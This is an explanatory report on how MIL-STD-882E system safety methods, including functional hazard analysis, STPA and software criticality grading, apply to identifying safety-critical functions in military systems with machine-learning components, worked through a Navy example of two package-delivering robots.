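# Identifying the safety-critical functions of military AI systems and tracing what feeds them in development and operation

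## What a safety-critical function is, and what AI changes

A safety-critical function is a system function whose failure or incorrect operation leads directly to death, grave injury or a very costly loss. The term comes from system safety engineering, which looks for ways equipment can cause accidental harm and then designs them out or makes them less likely. The United States armed forces base this work on one document, MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It applies to the hardware and software of any system the department develops.

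Machine learning now performs some of the functions in military systems. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, gives the example of the Ground Based Operational Surveillance System, a mobile set of cameras and infrared sensors whose software detects people and vehicles in video and follows them from frame to frame. Whether that detection is safety-critical depends on how its output is used. In the system Green describes, the output goes to a display that people watch. If the same detector were connected to a weapon that fires by itself, a single error could kill someone. Because the algorithm alone doesn't show whether a function is safety-critical, an engineer has to start from the harm, trace it back to the function, and only then ask whether a learned model performs that function and what went into the model.

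### From hazard to safety-critical function

A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to one. Destroying the target that a missile's crew chose is not a mishap because the damage is intended, but hitting a friendly truck by mistake is.

Bruce Nagy, who works on systems safety at the Navy's weapons division in China Lake, California, developed guidelines for building AI, using as his example a pair of autonomous robots that must deliver hazardous packages to the right person. Suppose a package contains explosives and a robot mistakes a bystander for the recipient. This is a hazard, but nobody has been harmed yet. If the robot hands over the package and the bystander dies, that is a mishap. If the robot confused the two people because it was trained on a mislabelled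 photograph, the photograph would be a causal factor, the standard's term for a mechanism that triggers the hazard.

A hazard's severity is based on its worst credible outcome. There are four severity categories, and a hazard belongs in a category if it meets any one of the criteria in that category's row.

| Severity | Harm to people | Loss in money | Harm to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
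| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Significant but reversible |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | $100,000 to under $1 million | Moderate and reversible |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

These thresholds have some odd consequences. An accident that kills one person is in the same category as one that kills fifty, or one that destroys a $10 million drone with nobody near it. An accident that causes little financial loss and puts two people in hospital without lasting disability is marginal, but it becomes critical if a third person is hospitalized.

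A safety-critical function is one whose failure to operate, or incorrect operation, will directly result in a catastrophic or critical mishap. An analyst has to consider both kinds of failure, because often only one of them is dangerous. For example, a robot that recognises the wrong person may kill, while one that recognises nobody just brings its package back. An emergency stop is usually more dangerous when it fails to operate than when it operates unnecessarily. Safety-significant functions are a wider class that also includes functions that can only lead to a marginal or negligible mishap.

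The word "directly" keeps the list of safety-critical functions fairly short. The Department of Defense uses a looser test for items, which are individual pieces of hardware or software. An item is safety-critical if it could contribute to a catastrophic or critical hazard, or if engineers included it to mitigate one. The robot's camera and a separate program that checks the robot's decisions don't hand anything to anyone, but both can qualify under this test.

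The definition of a safety-critical function does not depend on probability. A function whose error would kill someone stays safety-critical however rarely the error occurs, so a developer cannot use a good test record to take it off the list. The standard does combine probability with severity to assess risk, and its lowest probability level short of elimination, "improbable", generally means less than one chance in a million. For software, the amount of work the function requires depends on severity and on a grade for how much control the software has over the hazard.

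### How a learned model comes about

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rule, whereas in machine learning the developer supplies examples and an optimisation procedure searches for numbers that let the model reproduce them. The most familiar form is supervised learning, where each example pairs an input with a label, the answer somebody has marked as correct. For the robots, the inputs might be photographs of people and the labels "recipient" or "not recipient".

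The network itself is a long piece of fixed arithmetic, f, with adjustable numbers in it called weights, w. Given a photograph x, it computes an output f(x; w). Training looks for weights that make the average error, or loss, small over n labelled examples:

L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

Here yᵢ is the label of photograph xᵢ, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from that label. The procedure runs examples through the network, works out which small change to each of its weights would lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats. A large model has millions or billions of weights. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the loss can count objects the network missed, put in the wrong class or placed in the wrong position. The loss seldom reaches zero, and even a loss of zero would guarantee nothing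 about new photographs, because the formula averages only over the collected examples.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out sequences of actions and receives rewards or penalties, which take the place of labels. Many developers now begin with a pre-trained model, which has already learned general patterns from a very large collection of text or images, and train it further for their own task. Some of the model's training therefore predates the project that uses it, and another organisation may have chosen the data for that first round, which is much larger than the data used in the second.

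When the tests satisfy the developer, they save the weights to a file and load it onto the robot. Design time covers the work up to that release, which consists of specifying the model, collecting and labelling data, training, and testing. Run time begins when the released model is active in operation. The model then performs inference, which means computing an output from a new input. The weights normally stay fixed, so a robot that misidentifies someone will make the same mistake again if the camera delivers the same picture. Some systems keep learning in the field, which Green counts among the challenges for systems engineering. In such a system, part of design time continues during operation, and the model in use is no longer exactly the one the reviewers examined.

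Different things go wrong before and after deployment. Green reproduces a list by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School that sorts the causes of AI hazards by when they occur. The causes before deployment include biased or corrupted training data, wrong labels, missing rare cases and a loss function that rewards the wrong thing. Those after deployment include errors in the operational data, situations too complex for the system, operator mistakes and attacks. Some causes don't fit neatly into one group. Johnson puts overfitting, where a model follows its training data so closely that it fails on other data, in the second group. Overfitting shows up in operation, but its cause lies in training, so an investigator who looked only at the robot's logs would not find that cause.

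### Operating conditions

At best, a learned model works in circumstances like those its data came from. Developers therefore state the range of places, weather, targets, sensors and uses they built it for. Civil aviation calls this range the operational design domain. For example, a car might drive itself only by day on dry freeways. For the delivery robots, the conditions might be paved paths, daylight, a particular model of camera and recipients with uncovered faces.

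Outside those conditions, a system can cause harm even when no part is broken. In snow, the robot may walk up to the wrong person while its camera, processor and software all work as their makers intended. Classical failure analysis looks for faults, so it tends to miss this kind of harm. The car industry has a separate standard for it, ISO 21448, which covers systems that operate as intended in situations beyond their capabilities.

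It is also easier to write down the operating conditions than to collect data that match them. The document may specify "daylight" when every training photograph was taken around noon in June. The National Academies doubt that anyone can precisely define "coverage" of the data. An image contains so many numbers that, measured pixel by pixel, every picture is far from every other one. Many projects also train on data collected for another purpose, without operating limits in mind. At run time, it is difficult to tell with existing methods whether the training data covered a new picture. General-purpose pre-trained models are the hardest case, since only the mass of data they learned from defines their range. In military use, an opponent also has strong reason to push the system out of its range through camouflage, deception or false data.

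### Why reading the code says little about a trained network

Assurance of conventional critical software relies heavily on code review and testing. Reviewers read the source code and trace each part to a written requirement. Testers then run the program until every branch has executed, which means that each "if" in the code has gone both ways at least once. For example, if a rule stops a robot when a person is less than two metres away, a reviewer can see the number in the code and ask whether it is right, and a tester can enter distances of 1.9 and 2.1 metres and check whether the robot stops.

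The code that runs a neural network has little of this kind to read. For every picture, a typical design multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products, sets negative sums to zero, passes the results to the next layer and repeats. A few photographs may be enough to execute every line and every branch, so a tester could correctly report complete coverage even if the program mistakes a bystander for the recipient. If someone replaces the weight file with one from a network that recognises tanks, the robot behaves completely differently although the code is unchanged.

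According to the National Academies, it is impossible to look inside a large model for errors or gaps in coverage, because researchers can see that a network extracts informative features from images but have trouble determining what those features are and where they end. Treating each unit of the network as a branch and testing them all does not help much either. A branch in ordinary code exists because some requirement called for it, so testing the branch tests the requirement, but no requirement corresponds to an individual weight. More broadly, the National Academies find that established techniques against systematic software faults generally do not fit machine learning, because a specification does not drive its development.

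In a well-known demonstration, an image classifier called AlexNet labeled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after a change too slight for the human eye to notice, even though its code had no errors.

Developers can still test a system on many new pictures and measure its error rate, but that rate is too high. According to the National Academies, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while safety standards expect the most critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since one figure counts wrong pictures and the other counts failures of a whole subsystem, which may capture the same person in many frames and use other sensors. Still, no plausible correction for these differences would close the gap, and the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close through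 statistical learning alone. They conclude that designers must build systems that can make decisions while their perception is substantially uncertain.

Code review still matters. Ordinary code fetches the camera image, shrinks it, converts units and turns the network's score into a decision to hand over the package, and a bug in any of these steps can kill someone, just as a bad weight can. The military standard also covers the weights, because it defines software as computer instructions together with computer data, and a weight file is computer data. A developer therefore cannot claim that the rules for critical software do not apply to the weights. But the developer has no accepted way to meet those rules, and civilian standards offer little help. The international committee responsible for AI standards acknowledges that many safety standards do not directly consider machine learning,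 and that some forbid certain uses of it.

### Who decides and who reviews

The program office makes the first judgement about which functions are critical. Its head, the program manager, is the government official responsible for a system's development, production and upkeep. The program manager and the contractor record hazards, their severity and the measures against them in a shared tracking system. Before the military system exposes people to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the remaining risk. Separate Pentagon instructions determine which official, and for the two highest of the four risk levels, a representative of the future users must formally agree first. New evidence from the field, such as a mishap report, can reopen the decision.

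If a contract invokes MIL-STD-882E without naming specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general process bind the contractor. Functional hazard analysis, which lists a system's functions and identifies how each can fail, is one of the tasks that a contract has to name. A reviewer who receives no such analysis should first check whether the contract required it.

Boards outside a weapons program check its work. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* lists an Army Weapon System Safety Review Board and, for the Air Force, separate bodies for conventional munitions, directed-energy weapons and nuclear weapons. The Navy has the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, run by the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which also sponsored Nagy's research on AI. For software, the services share the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, which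 has a Technical Review Panel. The Authorities were still active in the summer of 2026. *Developing a Software System for the Department of War?* (Mutuel, 2026) announced a morning session with Army, Navy and Air Force presenters on what developers should expect from the panel.

Crewed and uncrewed aircraft also need approval from their service's airworthiness authority, and a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, contains the certification criteria. Army aviation has begun to adapt its safety certification to AI. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes the plans of the safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. Safety certification there supports "materiel release", the process that clears equipment for soldiers to use in tests, training or operations.

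### Where the standard stands

GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, dates MIL-STD-882 to July 1969. Revision E, of May 2012, added functional hazard analysis and software safety practices, but it contains no guidance on AI or machine learning.

The Air Force, which maintains the text, drafted revision F in January 2021. Green quotes its cover letter, which called the existing guidance on these subjects "woefully lacking" and pointed out that software safety analysis had for years assumed that software was deterministic. The draft brought machine learning into the software assurance process, but its grading scheme for AI was unfinished. In February 2021, the Pentagon's standardization officials decided to set up a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group, whose job included considering whether the department should keep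 its own standard at all. Federal agencies must use civilian standards where that is lawful and practical.

Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 potential civilian replacements and drew up ten essential elements that a replacement had to contain. Only one candidate, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010, merited a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before a system exposes people to its hazards. In 2023 the group turned to the gaps in the existing standard and expected that work to take two or three months. Meanwhile, the department issued Change 1 to revision E on 27 September 2023, which added considerations of civilian harm and editorial corrections but nothing about AI.

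*MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation by DeLuca and Vega (2024) to a defense industry conference, reported that the list of gaps had reached 62 by October 2024. The slides don't include the list, so it is unclear how many of the gaps concern AI. Revision F would follow only if the working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, and revision G might come after that.

Revision F of MIL-STD-882 had apparently not appeared by September 2026. A safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still cites MIL-STD-882E. On 1 September, Change 1 was the newest item in the revision history on GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for an older edition, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996). A commercial catalogue can be out of date, so anyone about to cite the standard in a contract should check ASSIST, the Pentagon's official database. Unless ASSIST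 lists a newer edition, an engineer assessing a learned model is working from revision E with Change 1 and has to find the AI-specific steps elsewhere.

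## Listing the functions and finding the ones that can cause a mishap

Functional hazard analysis, Task 208 in MIL-STD-882E, identifies the functions that could cause a mishap. The Department of Defense wants a first version as early as possible in a project and an update whenever the design or the way of operating changes. For a system with learned components, the first version usually comes before anyone has trained a model. The analyst works from a description of the planned system and any mishap reports from similar systems.

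### The robots in detail

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Loren Edwards applied the procedure to the two delivery robots in their 2021 conference paper, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. The system is fictional, but they modelled its architecture and code on naval commands' research at the time. In 2021 they had analysed the design of all its AI functions and were still building the system.

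Two identical pickup trucks each carry one of two identical robots part of the way to a single recipient. The robots walk the rest and must arrive at the same moment, by different routes if necessary. A mission planner chooses the robots and the routes beforehand. It uses several statistical and learned methods to pick a stored model that suits the mission, estimate missing data, and look for the best performance the robots can manage in the worst expected conditions. The robots follow the planner's waypoints by GPS while conventional software steers them around obstacles.

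At a certain distance from the recipient, a separate switching function hands navigation over to a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. This network uses colour and infrared pictures from the robot's sensor to look for the recipient's side profile and steer towards that person, while avoiding obstacles and anyone who tries to steal the package. The developers have some real pictures of recipients, but most of the training images and all of the backgrounds, including the buildings, rain and night lighting, are synthetic.

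A second network controls the robot's body and keeps the package secured during the walk. When the recognition network signals that the recipient is close, the second network slows the robot, releases the fastening and extends the arms. Another component uses reinforcement learning to adjust the robots' speed and direction so that they arrive together, and it keeps updating as they move.

The robots may have to work in rain and among traffic, other robots and many pedestrians, some of whom look very much like the recipient from the side. The packages are hazardous and valuable, and Nagy and Sivapragasam classify delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. The robots have to arrive together because the recipient leaves after receiving the first package, and a robot that arrives later may give its package to somebody else.

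### From a function to a severity

The analyst first divides the system into subsystems and major components and records what each one does, along with what passes across each interface between them and in which direction. These descriptions have to be exact enough to distinguish success from failure. The Navy paper describes the network as recognising side profiles in one passage and faces in another. An analyst would have to settle which is meant before going on, because a man who looks straight at the robot is an easy case for a network designed to recognise faces and a hard one for a network designed to recognise side profiles.

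The next step is to work out how each function can fail. Task 208 lists loss of function, degraded function or malfunction, and functioning out of time or out of sequence. In practice, an analyst can ask what happens if a function produces no output, a wrong output, an output at the wrong time, or an output when none is wanted. For the recognition network, the answers might be as follows.

- No output: the robot finds nobody and carries its package back.
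- Wrong output: the robot picks out a bystander and walks up to them.
- Wrong time: the network recognises the recipient correctly but a few seconds late, when another person is standing in that spot.
- Unwanted output: the network reports a recipient in the middle of a busy crossing, and the robot unfastens the package there.

The analyst then traces each failure to its next effect and from there to the final mishap. Task 208 requires both, and the next effect is useful because it often marks the last point at which something could still stop the accident. Severity depends on the worst credible outcome. The bystander might put the box down and walk away, but someone who takes explosives home may well die, so the analyst records a death. The severity table refers only to what a hazard "could" result in, so the analyst has to judge how far-fetched a chain of events must be before leaving it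 out, and should record that assumption.

The worked table in the Navy paper covers the mission planner. The table below shows roughly what the procedure gives for five functions across the whole example. Only its grade for a wrong delivery comes from Nagy and Sivapragasam.

| Function | Failure | Next effect | Worst credible outcome | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route to the recipient | Wrong output: the waypoints end near another person | The network starts its search among strangers | A stranger receives the package and dies | Catastrophic |
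| Switch navigation to the network at the right distance | Wrong time: the switch comes too early | The network searches a longer stretch of street, with more lookalikes | A lookalike receives the package and dies | Catastrophic |
| Recognise the recipient | Wrong output: the network picks a bystander | The robot offers the bystander its package | The bystander dies | Catastrophic |
| Recognise the recipient | No output: the network finds nobody | The robot carries its package back | The delivery fails and nobody is hurt | None |
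| Bring both robots to the recipient together | Wrong time: the second robot is late | The recipient has already left | Someone else receives the second package and dies | Catastrophic |
| Hold the package and release it to the recipient | Unwanted output: the robot lets go while walking | The package lies in the street | A passer-by picks it up and dies | Catastrophic |

Nearly every row has the same grade because the package is so dangerous that everything leading up to the handover inherits its severity. Severity alone therefore does little to shorten the list, but the word "directly" in the definition of a safety-critical function could. A wrong recognition or a dropped package can kill directly, whereas a bad waypoint kills only if the recognition network also accepts a stranger. Nagy and Sivapragasam don't make this distinction and place navigation, sensor data, image recognition and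 timing under the wider heading of safety-significant functions.

The standard doesn't define "directly" any further. A cautious reading treats a function as critical unless a safeguard of known quality stands between its failure and a death. Here only a learned network stands between them, and nobody knows its error rate yet, so all five functions belong on the critical list for now.

The rest of Task 208 builds on this table. The analyst assigns each function to hardware, software or a person, grades the software functions by how much control they have over the hazard, and writes requirements to remove the hazard or make it less likely. For the dropped package, a requirement might be to add a mechanical lock that the walking software cannot open.

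### Which harms count

Only unintended harm is a mishap, so the scope of the robot analysis depends on who the recipient is. The paper never identifies the recipient, but its references to seekers and waypoints suggest that the robots may stand in for guided weapons. If so, harm to the recipient is the purpose of the mission, and the analysis covers only harm to anyone else.

Injury to a bystander counts as a mishap whether or not the bystander belongs to the armed forces. A U.S. Air Force glossary quotes the department's instruction on reporting mishaps, which includes injury to outsiders and damage to private property caused by the department's activities. MIL-STD-882E makes one exception to the rule that the harm must be unintentional. It counts environmental damage even when the event that caused it went as planned, as when a routine test launch pollutes a river.

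Theft is hard to classify because the thief acts on purpose. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that engineers would normally leave it to security specialists, but they count it as a safety concern so that they can study how the network avoids thieves. The choice is also defensible because the operators did not intend the package to kill a thief or a passer-by.

Civilian deaths in a deliberate attack are harder to classify. If a system mistakes a school for a barracks, the deaths are unintended and the event is a mishap. But if a commander orders an attack on a real barracks expecting it to also kill people next door, nothing unplanned has happened and every function may have worked.

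Change 1 to the standard, from September 2023, deals with part of this. According to Hales, it adds a definition of civilian harm that covers civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects, resulting from military operations during hostilities. The harm does not have to be accidental to meet that definition. Where practicable, the definition also includes harm to the services and infrastructure that civilian life depends on. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, mention clean water, food, shelter and electricity, and quote a department instruction that excludes "mere inconveniences".

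Change 1 also adds civilian harm to the examples of requirements that a program must identify at the start, write into its specifications and pass on to subcontractors. (Hales places this in paragraph 4.3.1.b, as in the 2012 numbering, while DeLuca and Vega's slides have 4.4.1.b.) The examples of features in the Pentagon plan that led to the change were making a weapon safe, aborting an attack after launch, and adjusting the size of the explosion.

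Hales's list of changes includes no new definition of a mishap. Civilian deaths therefore enter the analysis in two ways. Accidental deaths appear as outcomes in the failure table, while foreseeable deaths from an intended attack appear, if at all, as requirements. A requirement can also add rows to the failure table. Once a program adopts a requirement for an abort after launch, "abort" becomes a function that can fail, and its failure when a child walks into view is listed in the table as catastrophic.

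### When nobody has written down what the function should do

To list wrong outputs, an analyst has to know what a right one would be. For conventional software, a written specification defines this. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguish two kinds of specification. An extensional specification defines which output belongs to which input, and an intensional one gives the rules or method the program must follow to compute the output. Engineers verify a program by comparing its behaviour with the specification, and validate it by checking that the specification captures what the people concerned wanted.

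A learned function usually has neither kind of specification. Its developers choose a data set and a training objective, and whatever those two imply is the specification. Kroll and Berzins ask what anyone can verify such a function against. The robots need a network because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up the recipient. The closest thing to a specification is the set of labels on the training photographs, which covers only those photographs and includes any labelling mistakes. If someone labelled a bystander as the recipient, a network that selects that bystander to receive the package conforms to its data.

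For whole functions, the difficulty is smaller than it sounds. "Offer the package to the recipient and to nobody else" is a clear requirement, and an observer on the street can tell whether the robot met it, which is enough to fill in a row of the table. Degraded function is harder to identify. Task 208 lists it among the failures, but a network that recognises people less reliably in rain may be doing as well as its training data allow. Before that can be called degraded, somebody has to set a figure as part of the design, such as the share of recipients the network must recognise in heavy rain, because the training process won't supply one.

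Kroll and Berzins describe a way to recover part of a specification. Engineers set bounds on what the learned component may do and argue that anything within those bounds is safe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example of such a bound from automated driving. The system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A test team with its own instruments can check the safety requirement without knowing how the car perceives the road.

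A comparable bound for the robots might keep the package locked whenever the robot is outside a marked delivery area. The recognition network could then make any number of mistakes on the way without causing a death. The bound depends on assumptions, which Kroll and Berzins say are difficult to validate and often shift. The lock would not protect a bystander who wanders into the marked area, or people elsewhere if the robot's position estimate is wrong.

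### Does AI leave a gap in this step?

Nagy and Sivapragasam report finding no gaps in functional hazard analysis when they used it to identify the safety significance of an AI function. They argue that the severity and software grades are the same however the function is implemented. For example, the package kills the bystander whether a trained network or a hand-written rule chose the wrong person. They do see a gap in the next stage, because the most critical software needs code-level tests that make little sense for a trained network. They also add three columns to the table for questions about whether a function needs AI and autonomy at all.

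This claim is convincing about consequences, and it is useful because the analyst can do the work before anyone has decided how to build the function. But Task 208 also requires an estimate of how probable each failure is, and AI does affect that estimate. Devoid and Middendorf point out in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* that the probability of a misclassification is hard to determine and that a slight change in operating conditions can alter a model's success rate considerably. A rate measured on a test range may therefore be a poor guide to performance in a nearby town.

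Devoid and Middendorf, of the safety contractor A-P-T Research, go further and call it a mistake to think that an ordinary software safety program can deal with AI components. They warn that hazard sources nobody mitigates at the component level "will be missed" by such a program. They want separate analyses of the component's role in the system, its operating conditions, its data and the model itself. Their 2024 conference paper presents the company's own process and describes no trial in which an ordinary program missed a hazard source, so the warning rests on the engineers' experience.

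The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Devoid and Middendorf are mostly concerned with causes. A mismatch between the training data and the streets where the robot walks would explain why it picks the wrong person, but the failure table already lists "picks the wrong person". An analyst can identify a dangerous function without knowing what will make it go wrong, and traces the data and components later.

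The "no gaps" claim is harder to defend against accidents in which no function fails. Task 208 equates hazards with the consequences of "functional failure or malfunction", although the standard's general definition of a hazard does not require anything to fail. The car industry has the same problem. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard that ties hazards to behaviour that departs from the design intent, with what driverless taxis have done on real streets. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases in which the taxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. Often the taxi had done what its designers intended and stopped because it could not handle the situation safely. Nobody has definitively shown that these incidents hurt anyone, but blocking a fire engine still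 puts people in danger.

The same thing could happen to the one harmless row in the robot table. A robot that finds nobody is supposed to carry its package back. A cautious designer might instead want it to stop in the road and look around, but then it may block an ambulance while carrying explosives.

### One hazard, analysed twice

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled instead of how it fails. The safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has adopted it for systems with AI, and Mutuel describes its four steps. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Third, they check the commands for unsafe control actions, which are those that lead to a hazard in a particular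 context. Finally, they work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could occur.

In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or out of order, or stops it too soon or too late. This list is close to the four questions of a functional hazard analysis, but STPA applies it to control actions, which can be unsafe in the wrong circumstances even if every component did what its designers wanted.

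The second robot running late takes up one row of the functional hazard analysis table. The obvious requirement is a limit on the delay, such as having the robot turn back if it is more than ten seconds behind.

An STPA team would begin with the loss, which is the death of someone other than the recipient. The hazard is that a robot offers its package when the recipient is not in front of it. In the control structure, the mission planner sends routes to the robots, the timing component controls their speed and direction, and the recognition network prompts the body network, which moves the arms. Each robot gets pictures from its own camera. According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, the robots store their pictures in separate databases and share no data. In the design as the paper describes it, the second robot gets no signal that the recipient has left.

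"Extend the arms" is therefore an unsafe control action whenever the recipient has gone, and the team now asks how that could happen. The second robot might be slow in the rain, which the failure table already covers. Or the first robot might be early, in which case the recipient leaves before the second robot arrives, even though the second robot is on schedule.

In another scenario, both robots arrive on time. The recipient turns to face the first robot, and the second, whose network learned to recognise side profiles, now sees the recipient from the front, so a bystander standing side-on looks like a better match. The timing function worked correctly, but the simultaneous arrival it produced contributed to the misidentification.

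This also changes the requirement. Instead of limiting the delay, the team might require the first robot to keep its package locked until the second is in position and both have identified the same person. That would prevent all three scenarios, provided the two networks don't make the same mistake. But no function in the design does this, and a functional hazard analysis cannot grade the failure of a function that isn't on the list. The claim of "no gaps" is therefore weakest for missing functions like this one.

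A good team might also have found the problem with the older method. Task 208 requires a description of every interface, which could reveal a missing link between the robots. All the functions involved in the three scenarios were also already on the critical list. Nagy and Sivapragasam's claim holds up fairly well for identifying which functions in a given design are safety-critical, but it doesn't extend to commands and feedback that are missing from the design.

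There is little evidence that STPA finds more in practice. Mutuel reports that the Army tried it on its planned new family of rotorcraft and their accompanying drones, and that it revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases for several disciplines. Her slides include no counts and no comparison with a functional hazard analysis of the same system. The method also needs an experienced facilitator and people who represent operations, maintenance, engineering and training, so the results depend heavily on who takes part. Mutuel presents STPA as a supplement to the standard's process and, for AI systems whose uses are still uncertain, as "not a complete solution". A program with limited time could reasonably run the functional hazard analysis on everything and use STPA only where several controllers act on the same person or weapon.

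### Methods designed for parts that break

Khlaaf argues more broadly against borrowing safety methods from other fields for AI without changing them. Her paper, which the security company Trail of Bits published in March 2023, responded to developers who had begun to apply techniques from hardware engineering and cybersecurity to machine learning, including large language models.

She criticises failure modes and effects analysis, in which an engineer asks how each part of a machine might break and what would follow. She also criticises fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Engineers who use these methods on hardware can rely on measured failure rates, because similar valves or relays fail at random. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the right conditions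 occur, and only a change to the design removes it. Methods that concentrate on single parts also miss failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system.

Khlaaf thinks that software safety methods are a better starting point, but she sees two obstacles. Developers cannot yet quantify the failures of learned models as they can for control equipment, so it is difficult to say how much risk is tolerable. The usual checks on ordinary code also do not apply to learned models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She also objects to defining safety as doing what a system's makers intended, since the intended behaviour may itself be harmful.

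Much of this criticism does not apply to functional hazard analysis, because it deals with functions, and a function can go wrong for any reason, random or systematic. Khlaaf recommends MIL-STD-882E as a basis for assessing AI, and says techniques such as STPA are also needed for behaviour that emerges when subsystems interact. Her objections apply to the parts of Task 208 closest to the hardware tradition, which break the system into components and require a probability for each failure.

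Khlaaf proposes tying the risk assessment to a written description of the operating conditions. She sorts these conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the points through which harm can enter or spread (such as sensors, training data and interfaces), legally protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors look for hazards under every heading, including those that seem to pose no risk. A general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular type of aircraft and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

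Applying this to the robots would improve the failure table in at least two ways. First, it would attach conditions to each row, since the worst credible outcome of a wrong recognition is different on a closed test range with nobody else present than on a crowded pavement. Second, it would reveal a hazard that the five functions do not suggest. If the network confuses people of one ethnic group more often than people of other groups, members of that group run a greater risk of receiving the package, and an average error rate would hide that difference.

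Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of a given harm outside the scope of her paper and calls it an open problem. An analyst who follows her proposal will therefore have a better list of hazards but still have no probabilities for the harms.

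## Grading how much control the software has

Under the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, analysts grade software by its degree of control over a hazard instead of its probability of failure. Developers usually write software for one application, so there is no history from which to estimate how often a single function will fail. The analyst combines the control grade with the hazard's severity to get a number that determines how much analysis and testing the function needs.

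Grading software by how much control it has suits learned models in one respect, because nobody has to supply a failure probability for them. But the resulting number later requires work that nobody can do on a neural network.

### The five control categories

The software control categories run from 1, for the most control, to 5, for none. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Category | What the software does | Military example |
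|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing and nobody else can detect a problem and step in before the mishap | An armed drone that picks its own target after its radio link has ended |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once, in a way fixed beforehand | A driverless supply truck with a separate radar that applies the brakes; a display that tells a pilot to release flares |
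| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions; in both cases several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition | A bomb-release computer whose command takes effect only if the pilot presses a consent switch and separate interlocks agree |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap | A program that suggests which trucks mechanics should inspect first, when they will inspect them all anyway |
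| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies or carries safety-significant information | A program that formats leave requests |

The standard calls whoever or whatever steps in a "control entity". It does not define the term, but Nagy and Sivapragasam count a human operator as one.

Category 5 excludes even software that only carries safety-significant data, such as radio software that passes on target coordinates without changing them.

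The slides for *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, a robot paper by Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), describe the control category as a grade for the software's "level of autonomy". The full definition also covers the software's command authority and the redundancy around it. At the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, Mutuel uses a separate scale for AI that runs from assisting a person to taking actions that nobody can override. Her office expects to receive systems up to the level just below the top, where a person can still override the AI. That level does not settle a system's control category, because an operator who may override a decision but has only half a second to do it can't prevent much.

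The numbering also causes confusion because a higher number means less control. Nagy and Sivapragasam themselves describe the same change as increasing the category in one place and reducing it in another.

### From category to criticality index

The next table combines the control category with the severity of the mishap. The result is the software criticality index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
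|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index comes with a minimum set of tasks, called the level of rigor. Here, "requirements" means what the software must do, "architecture" means its main parts and how they connect, and "design" means how each part works.

| Index | What the program must analyse | Testing | Risk on record if the work is incomplete |
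|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing further | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None | Not a safety matter |

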